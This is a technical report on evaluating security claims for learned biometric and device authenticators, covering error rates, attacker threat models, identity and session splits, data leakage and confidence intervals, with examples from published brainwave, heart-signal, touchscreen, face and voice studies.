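# Evaluating security claims for machine-learning authenticators: identity splits, nested validation and error bars

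## What a learned authenticator is and what a security claim says

A learned authenticator decides whether a person or device is who it claims to be, using a rule learned from data. Researchers have built such systems using faces, voices, touchscreen swipes, typing rhythm, heartbeats, brain activity and radio signals. Developers usually claim that their system is secure, meaning that it admits the right person and keeps out everyone else, including deliberate attackers. To test this claim, an evaluator records samples from a limited group of people. The result depends heavily on which of those people act as the legitimate user, which serve as examples of strangers during training, and which supply the attacker with data.

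Here, an identity is one person or device, and a sample is one recording from it. A collection of 500 swipes from each of 40 people has 20,000 samples but only 40 identities.

### From sensor to decision

Most systems that recognise people share the parts described in ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for measuring their accuracy. A sensor captures a sample, and a processor extracts its features, the measurements that are distinctive and repeatable. At enrolment, the system stores a new user's features as a reference. When someone later claims that identity, the system compares a fresh sample with the reference and decides whether to accept the claim.

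Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, attacked a simple brainwave authenticator. Electrodes on the scalp record a short stretch of electrical activity. The system computes how strongly each pair of channels varies together, takes the logarithm of the resulting matrix, and turns it into a vector scaled to length one. With 31 channels, the vector has 496 numbers. At enrolment, the system averages a user's vectors into a template. At login, it computes the cosine similarity between the new vector and the claimed user's template, which approaches 1 as their directions align. The system accepts the login if this score reaches a threshold.

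Tapal and Bagley set the threshold at the 10th percentile of genuine users' scores, so about one genuine trial in ten falls below it. That rate holds for the trials used to set the threshold, but a user whose signal has changed by the following week may fail more often.

### Separate classifiers and shared embeddings

Many learned authenticators replace the template with a classifier trained for one user, with that user's samples as the positive class and other people's samples as the negative class. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) describes this as the usual arrangement, and Tapal and Bagley also built a version of it on the same 496 numbers. Unlike a template, which depends only on the user's own recordings, the classifier's boundary also depends on the other people's samples, so a different set of strangers produces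 a different rule for the same user. These strangers are the defender-known outsiders, people with no right to the account whose samples the defender used in training.

Another approach is to use a shared embedding. One neural network, trained on many people, converts any sample into a list of numbers (the embedding) so that samples from the same person lie close together and samples from different people lie further apart. *NeuroShield* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2026) trained such a network on public brainwave recordings of 15,762 people. To enrol someone new, the system stores an embedding without changing the network. The comparison can be simple. *TypeNet* (2020), which applies the idea to typing, uses the average distance between the new sample's embedding and those of up to ten enrolled samples as the score.

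The two designs need different splits of the data. A classifier for one user has to be trained on that user, so the evaluator can hold back some of the user's samples but not all of them. But if the person who plays the impostor also appeared in the negative class, the classifier was trained to reject that person. Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022) point out in *FETA*, a study of touchscreen authentication, that a defender rarely has a particular attacker's data when building the model. *A Key to Your Heart* (2019), on heart signals, describes the remedy, which is to leave one other user out of training, keep that user in the test, and repeat with a different user each time.

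With a shared embedding, the evaluator can also keep everyone in the test set out of training, including the victims. Fallahi and colleagues divided their subjects into training, validation and test groups, with no one in more than one group. They took each test subject's template from the first recording session and the login attempts from later sessions.

The choice of split affects the measured error rate. *NeuroIDBench* (Chaurasia, Fallahi and colleagues, 2024) tested brainwave authenticators on nine public data sets under both arrangements. The average equal error rate, a summary of accuracy defined below, was 2.87% when the training data included the impostors and 4.6% when it did not.

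### The error rates

A zero-effort impostor is someone who presents their own unaltered sample under another person's identity. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of such attempts that the system accepts at a stated threshold. The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects at the same threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the FAR and raises the FRR. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. The EER is convenient for comparing systems, though few would be run at that threshold. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attack attempts that the system accepts at a stated threshold.

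The invented counts below come from one system at three thresholds, with 1,000 genuine attempts, 10,000 zero-effort attempts and 500 deliberate attacks.

| Threshold | Genuine rejected | FRR | Zero-effort accepted | FAR | Attacks accepted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 | 1% | 900 | 9% | 200 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 30 | 3% | 300 | 3% | 110 | 22% |
| 0.80 | 60 | 6% | 100 | 1% | 60 | 12% |

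This system has an EER of 3% at a threshold of 0.75. An attacker who prepares gets in 22% of the time at that threshold, which a reader could not have predicted from the FAR column.

Real systems can show a much wider gap. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt several published authenticators and sent them feature lists filled with random numbers. One system with an average FAR of 3% accepted as many as 78% of these inputs, so an attacker who knew only the length of the list and the permitted range of each number would need fewer than two tries on average. They explain this with a toy case that has one feature between 0 and 1. If the user's samples all lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it, a classifier that cuts at 0.5 makes no errors on human samples but accepts half of all random numbers. With many features, human samples occupy a tiny part of the space, and the classifier has to assign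 the rest to one side or the other without any data from it.

ISO/IEC's accuracy standard excludes people who deliberately try to subvert a system. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the industry body's rules for certifying authenticators, include a note that the FAR gives no information about a dedicated attack. FIDO therefore also measures the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the success rate of attacks that present a fake, such as a printed face, to the sensor. Research papers use the term FAR more loosely. Tapal and Bagley, for instance, use it for the share of forged signals that their target accepts, which is an attack success rate in this report's terms.

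### What a complete claim contains

Suppose a developer reports that an attack succeeds 2% of the time. Among fifty users, this could mean that each faces a 2% risk on every attempt, or that the attack always works against one user and never against the other 49.

The number of tries matters just as much. If each try has an independent 2% chance, five tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, and fifty tries with probability 64%. If the 2% instead arises because the attack always works against one victim in fifty and never against the others, further tries gain the attacker nothing. The word "try" also needs a definition, because FIDO counts transactions, and a single transaction may include several captures before the system returns a decision.

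A security claim also needs to state what data the attacker has. Tapal and Bagley distinguish the target, the enrolled person the attacker tries to log in as, from the donor, whose recording the attacker alters. The donor can be anyone, enrolled or not, provided that the recording has the same channels in the same places. An attacker with a recording of the target is in a far stronger position, and a figure of 2% on its own could refer to either kind of attacker. The claim needs to state the threshold too because, as the table shows, any system can have a low attack success rate if it also rejects a third of its own users. Tapal and Bagley therefore ran their attacks at five thresholds.

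How widely a test result applies depends on who was tested. FIDO requires each of three adult age bands to make up 25% to 40% of the test subjects, and advises laboratories to leave out identical twins. Passing therefore shows little about whether a face system would let an identical twin unlock the user's phone.

Some official requirements come close to a full claim. NIST, the US standards institute, sets conditions for biometric login in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* of July 2025. Zero-effort impostors may succeed at most once in 10,000 comparisons, in every demographic group and at one fixed threshold. The system should wrongly reject genuine users less than 5% of the time and have an IAPAR below 7%. It must impose a delay after five failures in a row and switch the biometric off after fifty. These limits rise to ten and a hundred if the system can detect fakes. FIDO's highest level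 for authenticators also specifies the size of the test: 245 subjects for the FAR and FRR, and 15 subjects and fourteen kinds of fake for the IAPAR.

For an attack that itself learns from data, a claim has to include more detail about what the attacker had. An invented example follows.

> The victims were 60 students and staff of one university, all enrolled on the same model of phone. The attacker had 20 swipes from each of 30 other people, none of whom had contributed to training the authenticator, and no swipes from any victim. The attacker saw only "accept" or "reject". We set the threshold to give an FRR of 5% on 40 separate validation identities and did not change it afterward. An attack succeeded if the system accepted any of five tries. We attacked the same victims with 20 batches of swipes, drawing a new set of 30 people for each batch. Of 1,200 attacks, 24 (2.0%) succeeded, with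 a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 2.8% for the average over batches. At the same threshold, the victims' FRR was 5.5% and the zero-effort FAR was 0.1% per try.

This claim is specific enough for a reader to dispute. The victims come from one university, and the claim doesn't cover an attacker who has filmed the victim's hand. Published claims are often less specific. *SoK* (2025), a review of the security of Wi-Fi biometrics, concludes that evaluation choices, often arbitrary ones, materially change the reported security figures.

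### Dividing the data

The 40 validation identities in the example are one part of the standard machine-learning split into training, validation and test sets. The system learns from the training set. The evaluator uses the validation set to choose settings, such as the threshold or the size of a network, and the test set to measure the final result. An evaluator who chooses settings on the test set picks the ones that happen to suit those samples, so the result will make the system look better than it is.

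A single split into training and test data wastes data, and its result depends heavily on chance. In k-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the data into k parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. *PromptPrint* (2026), which tries to recognise people by the way they write prompts for language models, uses five folds split by person. In each fold, about 828 users are enrolled and the other 206 or so act as impostors. An impostor's score is the best match against any enrolled user, so the test is harsher than one in which the impostor claims a single named identity. Cross-validation can also be used for tuning. *Touchalytics* (2012), an early study of touchscreen authentication, uses five folds within the training data to choose the settings with the lowest EER, then reports results on separate data.

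Repeated random splits are the looser alternative. The evaluator draws a training set at random, tests on the remainder, and repeats the process. *Tap-based User Authentication for Smartwatches* (2018) did this 30 times for each user and averaged the results. The evaluator can use any number of repeats, but some samples will land in the test set more often than others. Averaging over 30 repeats reduces the effect of any single random split, but it doesn't increase the number of people in the study.

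### Spread and uncertainty

Three quantities describe the results of repeated runs. One is the standard deviation, which measures how far individual results typically lie from their average. If the success rates of the 20 batches in the model claim have a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, the next batch could easily come out at 0% or 4%.

The standard error measures how uncertain the average is. For independent results it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number, here 1.8/√20, or 0.4 points. It shrinks as batches accumulate, whereas the standard deviation approaches the true spread of the results. Papers often print a plus-or-minus figure that could be either. Fallahi and colleagues report an EER of 7.71 ± 5.81% for their adapted network on their main data set. The 5.81 could mean that results vary widely around the average, if it is a standard deviation,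 or that the average itself is very uncertain, if it is a standard error.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. With 20 batches, the 95% interval extends about 2.1 standard errors to either side of the average, which gives the 1.2% to 2.8% in the claim. The 95% means that if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true average. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, call this property coverage and show that common methods can have much lower coverage than stated when many comparisons involve the same people. Certification rules can account for the uncertainty. FIDO requires the upper end of an 80% interval to be below its limit of one false accept in 10,000. In FIDO's simulation with 245 subjects, a system needed an observed rate of about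 one in 13,000 to meet that requirement.

An interval reflects only the sources of variation that the evaluator included, and a test of an authenticator has at least five. The victims can change, and so can the people whose data the attacker holds. The random seed, which sets a network's starting state and the order of its training data, can change while the people stay the same. When Chaurasia and colleagues reran an earlier brainwave method on the same public data, they got an EER of 1.13% instead of the original paper's 1.9%, and they suggested seeds, software versions and small differences in settings as the reasons. The recording session can also change, and because people swipe differently from one day to the next, Georgiev and colleagues collected data over 31 days. Single trials vary within a session, as one finger stroke differs from the next. Twenty runs that change only the seed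 may produce a very narrow interval, but that interval would not show how well the attack would work with data from another thirty people.

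## What the attacker knows and which identities play which part

A threat model describes what the attacker has and can do. To test a security claim, an evaluator has to turn that description into settings that another researcher could change. For learned authenticators, the five main settings are any samples the attacker has from the victim, any samples from other people, any access to the authenticator's design or scores, the number of queries the attacker can send to find out how the system responds, and the limit on tries at the victim's account.

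### Five settings for the attacker

A recording of the victim helps an attacker most if it comes from the sensor the authenticator uses, so saying only that the attacker has one leaves out an important detail. *Broken Hearted*, a 2017 attack on a wristband that recognised its wearer's electrocardiogram (the electrical signal of the heart), succeeded 81% of the time with recordings from the band itself. With raw recordings from other devices it succeeded 43% of the time, and converting them to resemble the band's signal raised that to 62%.

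The attacker's recording can even be of a different signal from the one the system checks. Krish, Paoletti and colleagues (2024), in *Biosignal Authentication Considered Harmful Today*, gave the attacker the victim's pulse waveform, which a smartwatch records and software can extract from a video of the face. A neural network turned the pulse into a forged ECG, and most of the ECG systems they rebuilt accepted a forgery within ten tries more than half the time. Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*, assumed an attacker with no samples from the victim.

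An attacker can learn how people differ in general from other people's samples. In *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*, Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019) needed such samples, along with the attacker's recordings of the victim's mouse movements, to build a surrogate, the attacker's own imitation of the authenticator. They took the other people's samples from a different public data set. An evaluator can vary both the number of other people and the number of samples from each.

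An attacker's access to the authenticator can range from none to a full copy of the model. The attacker in Tan and colleagues' study saw neither the model nor its decisions. On a data set of ten users, attacks built on a surrogate model fooled a convolutional network 34% to 41% of the time when the surrogate had a different architecture from the target, and 82% of the time when it had the same one. Knowing the architecture therefore roughly doubled the attacker's success rate, even without knowing the trained parameters.

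A query is a sample the attacker submits to learn from the answer, whereas a try is an attempt to enter the victim's account. Garcia and colleagues let their attacker see only "yes" or "no". In each round, the attacker trains a substitute model on the answers so far, uses an explanation tool to find the features that most affect that model's decision, changes those features and submits the result. This attack broke into a face authenticator in under 130 queries. Each query in the loop names the victim's account, so it is also a try, and NIST's limit of fifty failures would stop any run that had not succeeded by then. But the threat model also lets the attacker register accounts and query those, which would not count towards a lockout on the victim's account.

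The attacker should get as many tries as a real system allows. Krish and colleagues reported the cumulative success rate for one to ten tries. They stopped at ten because many systems, including Apple's phones, lock the user out then.

### Dividing the identities

These settings determine whose data the experiment needs and who must stay out of which part. There are five groups.

| Group | Purpose | Overlap that a threat model may permit |
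|---|---|---|
| Identities that train the authenticator | Teach it to tell people apart | Victims, if each user has a separate classifier |
| Attacker-known identities | Build the attack | Training identities, if the attacker has some of the defender's data |
| Validation identities | Choose settings and thresholds | None |
| Victims | Enrol, log in and come under attack | Training identities, as above |
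| Zero-effort test impostors | Measure the FAR | Other victims, each claiming someone else's account |

The victims' samples must also be divided, because some are used for enrolment, some may leak to the attacker and some test genuine logins. Tan and colleagues split each user's mouse recordings into two halves, one for the authenticator and one for the attacker. They kept each recording session within one half where they could. For users with only two or three session files, they cut a file only at gaps of at least two hours, so that movements made moments apart would not end up in different halves.

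*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in detecting forged speech that used these groups at scale. The organisers divided English recordings of more than 4,000 people into three sets with no speaker in common. The first set supplied the genuine speech in the competitors' training data. It was also used to train surrogate detectors, which the organisers reserved for the attackers to practise on. The attackers, a separate group of contributors, used the second set to build voice-cloning systems, cloned speakers from that set, and tuned the clones by querying the surrogates. They then cloned people from the third set, which supplied both the development and the evaluation speakers.

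So the attackers practised on one group of people and attacked another. They could query the surrogates but not the competitors' systems. In the track that tests speaker recognition and forgery detection together, the evaluation set has 737 speakers, of whom 367 are targets and 370 are non-targets, the competition's term for zero-effort impostors. A separate set of 785 speakers was used for development, and this report counts them as validation identities.

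Some competitors could use networks that others had already trained on Librispeech, a public speech collection, so the organisers also excluded Librispeech speakers from the evaluation set. An evaluator who checked only the experiment's own training files would have missed this overlap.

### Overlaps that a threat model can justify

The attacker may have some of the data that trained the authenticator. If the defender trained on public recordings, as Fallahi and colleagues did with brainwaves, anyone can download them, so forbidding the attacker to use them would be unrealistic. The evaluator can run the attack twice, drawing the identities known to the attacker first from the training set and then from outside it, and report the two results separately. If a single run mixes the two groups, the reader can't tell which attacker the result describes.

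Some attacker-known identities may also be enrolled users. Garcia and colleagues allow the attacker to know about users who are colluding or whom the attacker registered, but explicitly exclude the victim. That exclusion matters whenever an attack is said to need no data from the victim.

Experiments do not always match their stated threat models. Krish and colleagues state that the data used to train their signal generator need not include the victim. In their main experiment, however, they trained the generator on the first half of each person's recording and used the second half to train and test the authenticators. The generator had therefore learned from ECGs of the people it later impersonated, which gives the attacker more data than the threat model requires. In a comparison on one data set, they also tested generators trained on other data sets, which is closer to the stated threat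 model.

If the groups overlap, the attack may look stronger, as it could here, or the authenticator may look safer, as when it was trained on data from the test impostors. The evaluator should therefore record which groups each person belongs to.

### Two meanings of "known"

Papers use "known" both for people the defender has seen and for people the attacker has seen. More defender-known outsiders usually make the authenticator better at rejecting strangers, while more attacker-known identities help the attacker. "50 known identities" could therefore describe a stronger defence or a stronger attack.

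Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2020), in *Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization*, use "known" in the defender's sense. Their system recognises WiFi transmitters by the traces that small hardware imperfections leave in the signal. They divide 163 transmitters into an authorised set, a set of "known outliers" whose signals help train the system to reject unauthorised devices, and a set of unknown outliers that appear only in the test. With 10 authorised transmitters and 50 known outliers, the system told authorised devices from unknown ones with 98% accuracy on the days of training and 80% on a different day. These results concern zero-effort impostors, because the unknown devices sent their own unaltered signals. Nobody built an attack, so there were no attacker-known identities.

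Chaurasia and colleagues likewise call an attacker "known" if the authenticator has already processed the attacker's brainwaves, usually in training. Such an attacker may know nothing about the victim. A third usage applies "known" to the *method* of attack. *SpoofCeleb* (2024), a data set of forged speech, divides 1,251 speakers into 1,171 for training, 40 for validation and 40 for evaluation. Its validation set includes "known attacks from unknown speakers", meaning voice-cloning systems from the training data applied to speakers absent from it.

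The radio experiment also shows why validation identities should be separate from training identities. Hanna and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data for validation, but those signals came from the same authorised transmitters and known outliers as the other 80%. No new device appeared until the final test. When they compared network designs, the largest was the best at telling the authorised devices apart but worse than some smaller ones at detecting new devices. They attribute this to the network learning the characteristics of the known outliers, which lowers the validation loss but doesn't help it detect new devices. Validation on transmitters that were neither authorised nor known outliers could have revealed the problem before the test.

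### The authentication game

The amount of data on each side can be studied mathematically. Mor, Peterfreund and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks*, treat authentication as a game between an authenticator and an attacker who forges samples. Three numbers define what the players have:

- *k* is the number of samples that the victim gave at enrolment.
- *m* is the number of the victim's samples that leaked to the attacker.
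- *n* is the number of samples that the system demands at login.

The game begins by drawing a victim at random. The authenticator receives the *k* enrolment samples and fixes a rule for accepting or rejecting any set of *n* login samples. The attacker receives the *m* leaked samples and produces *n* forged ones, choosing the best response to the authenticator's rule. Neither player sees the other's samples of the victim. Half of all logins are genuine and half are attacks, and the authenticator's score is its expected accuracy:

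accuracy = ½ × P(accept a genuine login) + ½ × P(reject an attack)

In this report's terms, that equals 1 − (FRR + attack success rate)/2. The invented system in the first section had an FRR of 3% and an attack success rate of 22% at its middle threshold, so this accuracy would be 87.5%. An authenticator that rejects everyone scores 50%, so a sensible defender would score at least that much.

If *n* is at most *m*, the attacker can hold any authenticator to that floor of 50% accuracy by replaying *n* of the leaked samples. The leaked samples are real recordings of the victim, drawn in the same way as the samples in a genuine login, so a set of *n* of them has the same probability distribution as a genuine login. Whatever rule the authenticator uses, and however many enrolment samples it has, it accepts the replay and the genuine login with the same probability *p*, so its accuracy is ½*p*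 + ½(1 − *p*) = 50%.

An attacker therefore needs only one leaked sample to defeat a system that asks for a single sample, such as one photograph (*n* = 1). The defender then has to rely on something outside the game, such as a sensor that detects fakes, a random challenge that the user must answer, or a record of past logins that would expose an exact copy.

### When the attacker has too few samples

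If *n* is larger than *m*, the attacker has to invent some of the samples. Mor and colleagues solve this case exactly for Gaussian data. Each sample is a list of *d* numbers, equal to the victim's true average plus Gaussian noise. Both players know the noise distribution, but neither knows the victim's true average.

In the best attack, the attacker draws *n* random noise vectors, then shifts them all by the same amount so that their average equals the average of the *m* leaked samples. The more obvious attack is to draw *n* new samples around the leaked average. This adds a second error to the first, because the average of the new samples will not exactly match the leaked average.

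The authenticator's best rule is to accept a login if the average of its samples is close enough to the average of the enrolment samples. The difference between the two averages has variance 1/*n* + 1/*k* for a genuine login and 1/*m* + 1/*k* for the best attack, in units of the noise variance of one sample. Since *m* is smaller than *n*, forgeries tend to land further from the enrolment average, which helps the authenticator tell them from genuine logins. This advantage disappears as *m* approaches *n*.

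The formula gives these results when both sides use their best strategies, with five samples at enrolment, five at login and ten numbers in each sample.

| Leaked samples (*m*) | FRR | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 14% | 88% |
| 2 | 22% | 32% | 73% |
| 3 | 32% | 43% | 62% |
| 4 | 39% | 51% | 55% |

With a fifth leaked sample, the accuracy is 50%. The false reject rates are higher than most users would tolerate because the game assumes that half of all logins are attacks, which makes it worth turning away many genuine users.

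The accuracy depends on the three counts only through the ratios *m*/*n* and *m*/*k*. It also depends on *d*, because each additional number gives the authenticator another chance to detect the attacker's error. With samples of 100 numbers instead of ten, accuracy rises above 99.9% against one leaked sample but is still only about 66% against four. The authenticator can do better than 50% when the attacker has more of the victim's samples than the authenticator has, as long as the login requires more samples than the attacker has.

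Related theory suggests that an attacker can sometimes add a few samples without knowing the victim well. *Sample Amplification* (2019) studies when someone can enlarge a set of samples so that nobody can tell the result from a larger genuine set. For data with 10,000 possible values, on the order of 100 samples can be enough to begin doing this, whereas learning the whole distribution takes on the order of 10,000. *On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to a much wider class of distributions.

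### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that samples are independent once the victim is fixed, but real recordings often violate this assumption. Two hundred frames from one video share the same lighting, clothing and haircut, so they contain much less information than 200 photographs from different days. It is unclear whether an attacker with that video has *m* = 200 or something closer to *m* = 1. Mor and colleagues leave dependent samples, including video and audio, to future work.

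The other main assumption is that both players know the family of possible victims, meaning how people differ from one another and how one person's samples vary. A real attacker has to learn this from attacker-known identities. In effect, the attacker in the game has unlimited data about people in general and limited data only about the victim. Two attackers with the same leaked photograph both have *m* = 1, but one who also has samples from ten other people is probably much weaker than one who has samples from 6,000.

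Evaluators therefore have to report *m*, *n* and *k* with any robustness figure, and explain how the samples were collected. "The system resists forged faces with 85% accuracy" means little if the attacker had one leaked image and the login requires five, because the same system could fail completely against an attacker with five. Evaluators should also report how many other identities the attacker learned from.

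### The split in the experiments on real data

Mor and colleagues also trained neural networks as the authenticator and the attacker. For faces they used VoxCeleb2, a collection of videos of 6,112 people, with 5,994 for training and 118 for the test. The two networks trained against each other on the same 5,994 people, so the authenticator's training identities were also the attacker-known identities. The 118 test people were new to both networks. This setup matches the theory, in which both players have the same general knowledge, and is a reasonable model of a defender who trains on public data.

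They set *m* = 1, *n* = 5 and *k* = 5, and compared their authenticator with ArcFace, a leading face-recognition network at the time. ArcFace was 99.8% accurate when impostors presented images of a different person. Its accuracy fell to 59.8% when the attacker submitted the leaked image five times, and to 52.6% against the learned forgeries. If the threshold was the same throughout, the first figure implies an FRR of at most about 0.4%, so the learned attack must have succeeded at least about 94% of the time. Their own authenticator scored 89.7%, 83.7% and 82.2% on the same three tests, which is much better against forgeries but considerably worse against ordinary impostors.

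A second experiment used handwritten characters, so each "identity" was one of 1,623 characters rather than a person. The learned attack was not always the most damaging. It reduced a standard comparison network's accuracy to 78.5%, while repeating the one leaked image reduced it to 50.9%.

The paper reports no separate validation identities and no error bars for these tests. The attacker also learned from a single fixed set of people, so the results cannot show how much the attack's success would change with a different set.

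## How shared identities, sessions and devices inflate results

An ordinary random split ignores the groups described in the last section. The evaluator pools everyone's samples, randomly assigns 80% to training and tests on the rest. With 40 people and 500 swipes each, every person has about 400 swipes in the training set and 100 in the test set. When the evaluator builds a classifier for one person, the other 39 supply both the examples of strangers in training and the impostors in the test. The resulting FAR measures how well the system rejects those 39 people after training on about 400 swipes from each, but a real impostor would usually be someone outside that group.

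Researchers call this leakage because information about the test data reaches the classifier during training. Recording sessions or devices shared between the training and test sets can cause similar leakage, even when no person appears in both.

### What a random split hides

*Group Leakage Overestimates Performance*, a study of typing by Ayotte, Banavar and colleagues, illustrates the problem with artificial two-dimensional data. The genuine user's samples scatter around the origin with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. Each impostor's samples have the same scatter around a point four units from the origin, at a random angle, so many impostors together form a ring.

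Suppose the training data include only one impostor, directly to the right of the user. The best boundary is a vertical line halfway between the two. About 2.3% of each person's samples fall on the other's side of the line, so a test with the same impostor gives an EER of 2.3%. But an impostor directly to the left would get in almost every time. Averaged over all angles, the line accepts about two-thirds of strangers' samples. A random split can't reveal this, because its test samples come from the same impostor as its training samples.

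Training on more impostors forces the classifier to close off more directions, until its boundary surrounds the user. Ayotte and colleagues tested this with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. They set aside 100 impostors to represent the outside world and drew the training and test data from up to 51 others. As they added impostors, the EER rose under a random split and fell under a split by person, and the two curves met at around 30 impostors. The classifiers from both splits performed almost equally well against the 100 outsiders, so in this case leakage did little harm to the classifier itself. It did distort the error estimate, and only the split by person correctly predicted performance against the outsiders.

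The same study then used real data from 51 people, who each typed one password 400 times over eight sessions. When the same impostors could appear in training and test, the SVM had an EER of 3.98%. With 40 impostors in training and ten others in the test, the EER was 5.46%. A small neural network's EER rose from 3.54% to 4.90%. Ayotte and colleagues report these increases as 31% and 32% because they divide by the average of the two rates. Relative to the lower rate, the increases are 37% and 38%. They estimate that the two splits would give the same EER on these data only with at least 100 impostors, and perhaps more than 250. The stricter split still drew the genuine user's entries at random from the eight sessions, so even 5.46% is probably too low.

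### Splitting by identity

*Cancellable Template Design for Privacy-Preserving EEG Biometric Authentication Systems* (Wang, Wang and Hu, 2022) describes the usual procedure and a corrected one for a system that trains a separate classifier for each user.

| Step | Usual procedure | Corrected procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the people | Keep everyone in one group | Separate users from intruders |
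| Label the samples | For each person, "accept" their own samples and "reject" everyone else's | For each user, "accept" their own samples and "reject" the other users' |
| Train | Use 80% of all samples | Use 80% of the users' samples |
| Measure the FRR | Test on the person's remaining samples | Test on the user's remaining samples |
| Measure the FAR | Test on the other people's remaining samples | Test on the intruders' samples |

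On brainwave recordings from 109 people, switching from the usual procedure to the corrected one raised a support vector machine's false acceptance rate (FAR) from 0.37% to 3.23%, but its false rejection rate only from 7.80% to 8.75%. Identity leakage should produce this pattern, because it gives the classifier extra information about the impostors but no extra information about the user. With linear discriminant analysis, a simpler classifier, the FAR rose from 2.76% to 8.52%.

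The comparison is flawed because the corrected procedure enrolled 80 people and the usual one enrolled all 109. Some of the increase could come from training on fewer strangers. When Wang and colleagues cut the users from 80 to 30, with less training data per person, the SVM's FAR rose from 3.44% to 4.58%, so losing 29 people can hardly explain its ninefold increase. The same cut more than doubled LDA's FAR, from 10.09% to 22.52%, so the smaller group may account for more of LDA's rise.

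Overall accuracy fell only from 99.56% to 96.73%, which does not reflect most of the decline in performance. In the usual procedure, impostor samples outnumber genuine ones by 108 to 1, so a system that rejected everyone would be 99.1% accurate.

Evaluators can separate the identities in several ways. Chaurasia and colleagues divide people into four groups and test on each group in turn. *A Key to Your Heart* leaves out one person at a time, so nearly everyone's data can be used for training. With this split, its reported error within the first session rose from 3.22% to 5.86%. However, it also replaced the EER with an error rate at a threshold fixed during training, so the leak doesn't explain the whole difference. Georgiev and colleagues prefer to hold out half the people, because an evaluator who leaves out one attacker at a time may fit a separate threshold to each pair of user and attacker.

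Whichever method they choose, evaluators should split the data before doing anything else. Scaling features by averages from the whole data set, or generating synthetic samples from it, passes information about people in the test set into training. Georgiev and colleagues therefore computed the averages from the training data alone.

Training and test identities can overlap even when a system models only the legitimate user, because its feature extractor may have been trained on other people. *BioMoTouch* (2026), a touchscreen system, fits a model to the user's own touches and treats anything too unusual as an impostor. It extracts features with a network trained on another 15,200 touches from 38 people. The test also has to exclude those 38 people if the result is meant to apply to strangers.

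### How much attacker data changes touchscreen results

Georgiev and colleagues measured these effects most thoroughly, in the touchscreen study FETA. They first reviewed 30 studies that had each collected new swipe data. The median study had 40 users and two sessions. Of the 25 studies whose treatment of attackers they could classify, 20 (80%) included the test attackers in the training data. They also checked for five other problems: small samples, mixed phone models, randomly chosen training swipes, results given only for groups of swipes, and unavailable data or code. All 30 studies had at least one of the six problems, and none had shared its complete code.

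They then collected 1,194,451 strokes from 515 people. Paid online workers made up 470 of the participants and used their own iPhones, of nine models, for up to 31 daily sessions. They scrolled through a simulated social media feed to find particular posts, and swiped through photographs to count objects. The other 45 people came to a laboratory and each used three Android phones in one sitting. In the baseline experiment, an SVM trained without the attackers' data judged single left swipes with a mean EER of 8.4%.

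To measure the effect of attacker data, Georgiev and colleagues compared two protocols:

- **Exclude the attackers.** For each user, divide everyone else at random into two equal groups. Train on the user and one group, then use the whole of the other group as attackers.
- **Include the attackers.** Make the same division, but train and test within one group, using different swipes from the same people. Then repeat with the other group.

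Both protocols train on half of the other people, so they avoid the flaw in the brainwave comparison. With 40 users, including the attackers in training lowered the EER by 2.55 percentage points. The effect ranged from 6.9 points in the smallest groups to 0.3 in the largest. Each attacker supplies about a tenth of the negative training data in a group of 11, but less than 1% in a group of more than 100.

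Study size affects error rates even when nothing leaks. Georgiev and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of each size from the 470 remote users, always excluding the attackers. The mean EER was 9.14% with 40 users and 8.41% with 400, because a larger pool gives the classifier a more varied sample of strangers. Error rates also varied less between users in the larger groups. A small study that excludes attackers may therefore make a system look slightly worse than it would with more training data, but including them makes it look considerably better than it is.

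### Shared sessions

The genuine user's samples can leak too. A person's swipes within one session share a posture, mood and grip. If these swipes are split between the training and test sets, the classifier can recognise the session as well as the person. Georgiev and colleagues compared five ways of dividing each user's swipes, using data from the 409 people who had completed at least two sessions.

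| Division of the user's swipes | Mean EER |
|---|---|
| One session only, first half for training | 5.6% |
| All sessions mixed, training swipes chosen at random | 6.4% |
| All sessions in time order, earliest swipes for training | 8.6% |
| Whole sessions, earliest for training | 10.1% |
| Whole sessions, chosen at random for training | 10.2% |

Splitting swipes at random lowers the EER by 3.8 points compared with splitting whole sessions at random. The last two rows are almost equal, so it made little difference whether the classifier trained on sessions recorded after the test sessions. The lower EER seems to come from having the same session in both the training and test sets. A split in time order can also divide a session, which may be why its EER falls between the two extremes. Unlike the leak from attacker data, this one remained large with more than 400 people.

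Testing within a single session can inflate results even when no test identity appears in training. Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cardiac Features*, trained networks to decide whether two heartbeats came from the same person, and kept all test patients out of training. One network analysed eight leads of the electrocardiogram together, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. Its EER was 1.7% when both heartbeats came from one session. When they came from different sessions, typically about a year apart, its EER was 16.4%, worse than the 13.5% of a network that used a single lead. The researchers attribute this to the leads varying together in ways that depend on where a technician placed the electrodes that day, which a network that sees all the leads can learn. Averaging the scores of eight separate networks, one per lead, avoided most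 of this problem and gave an EER of 1.0% within a session and 5.6% across sessions.

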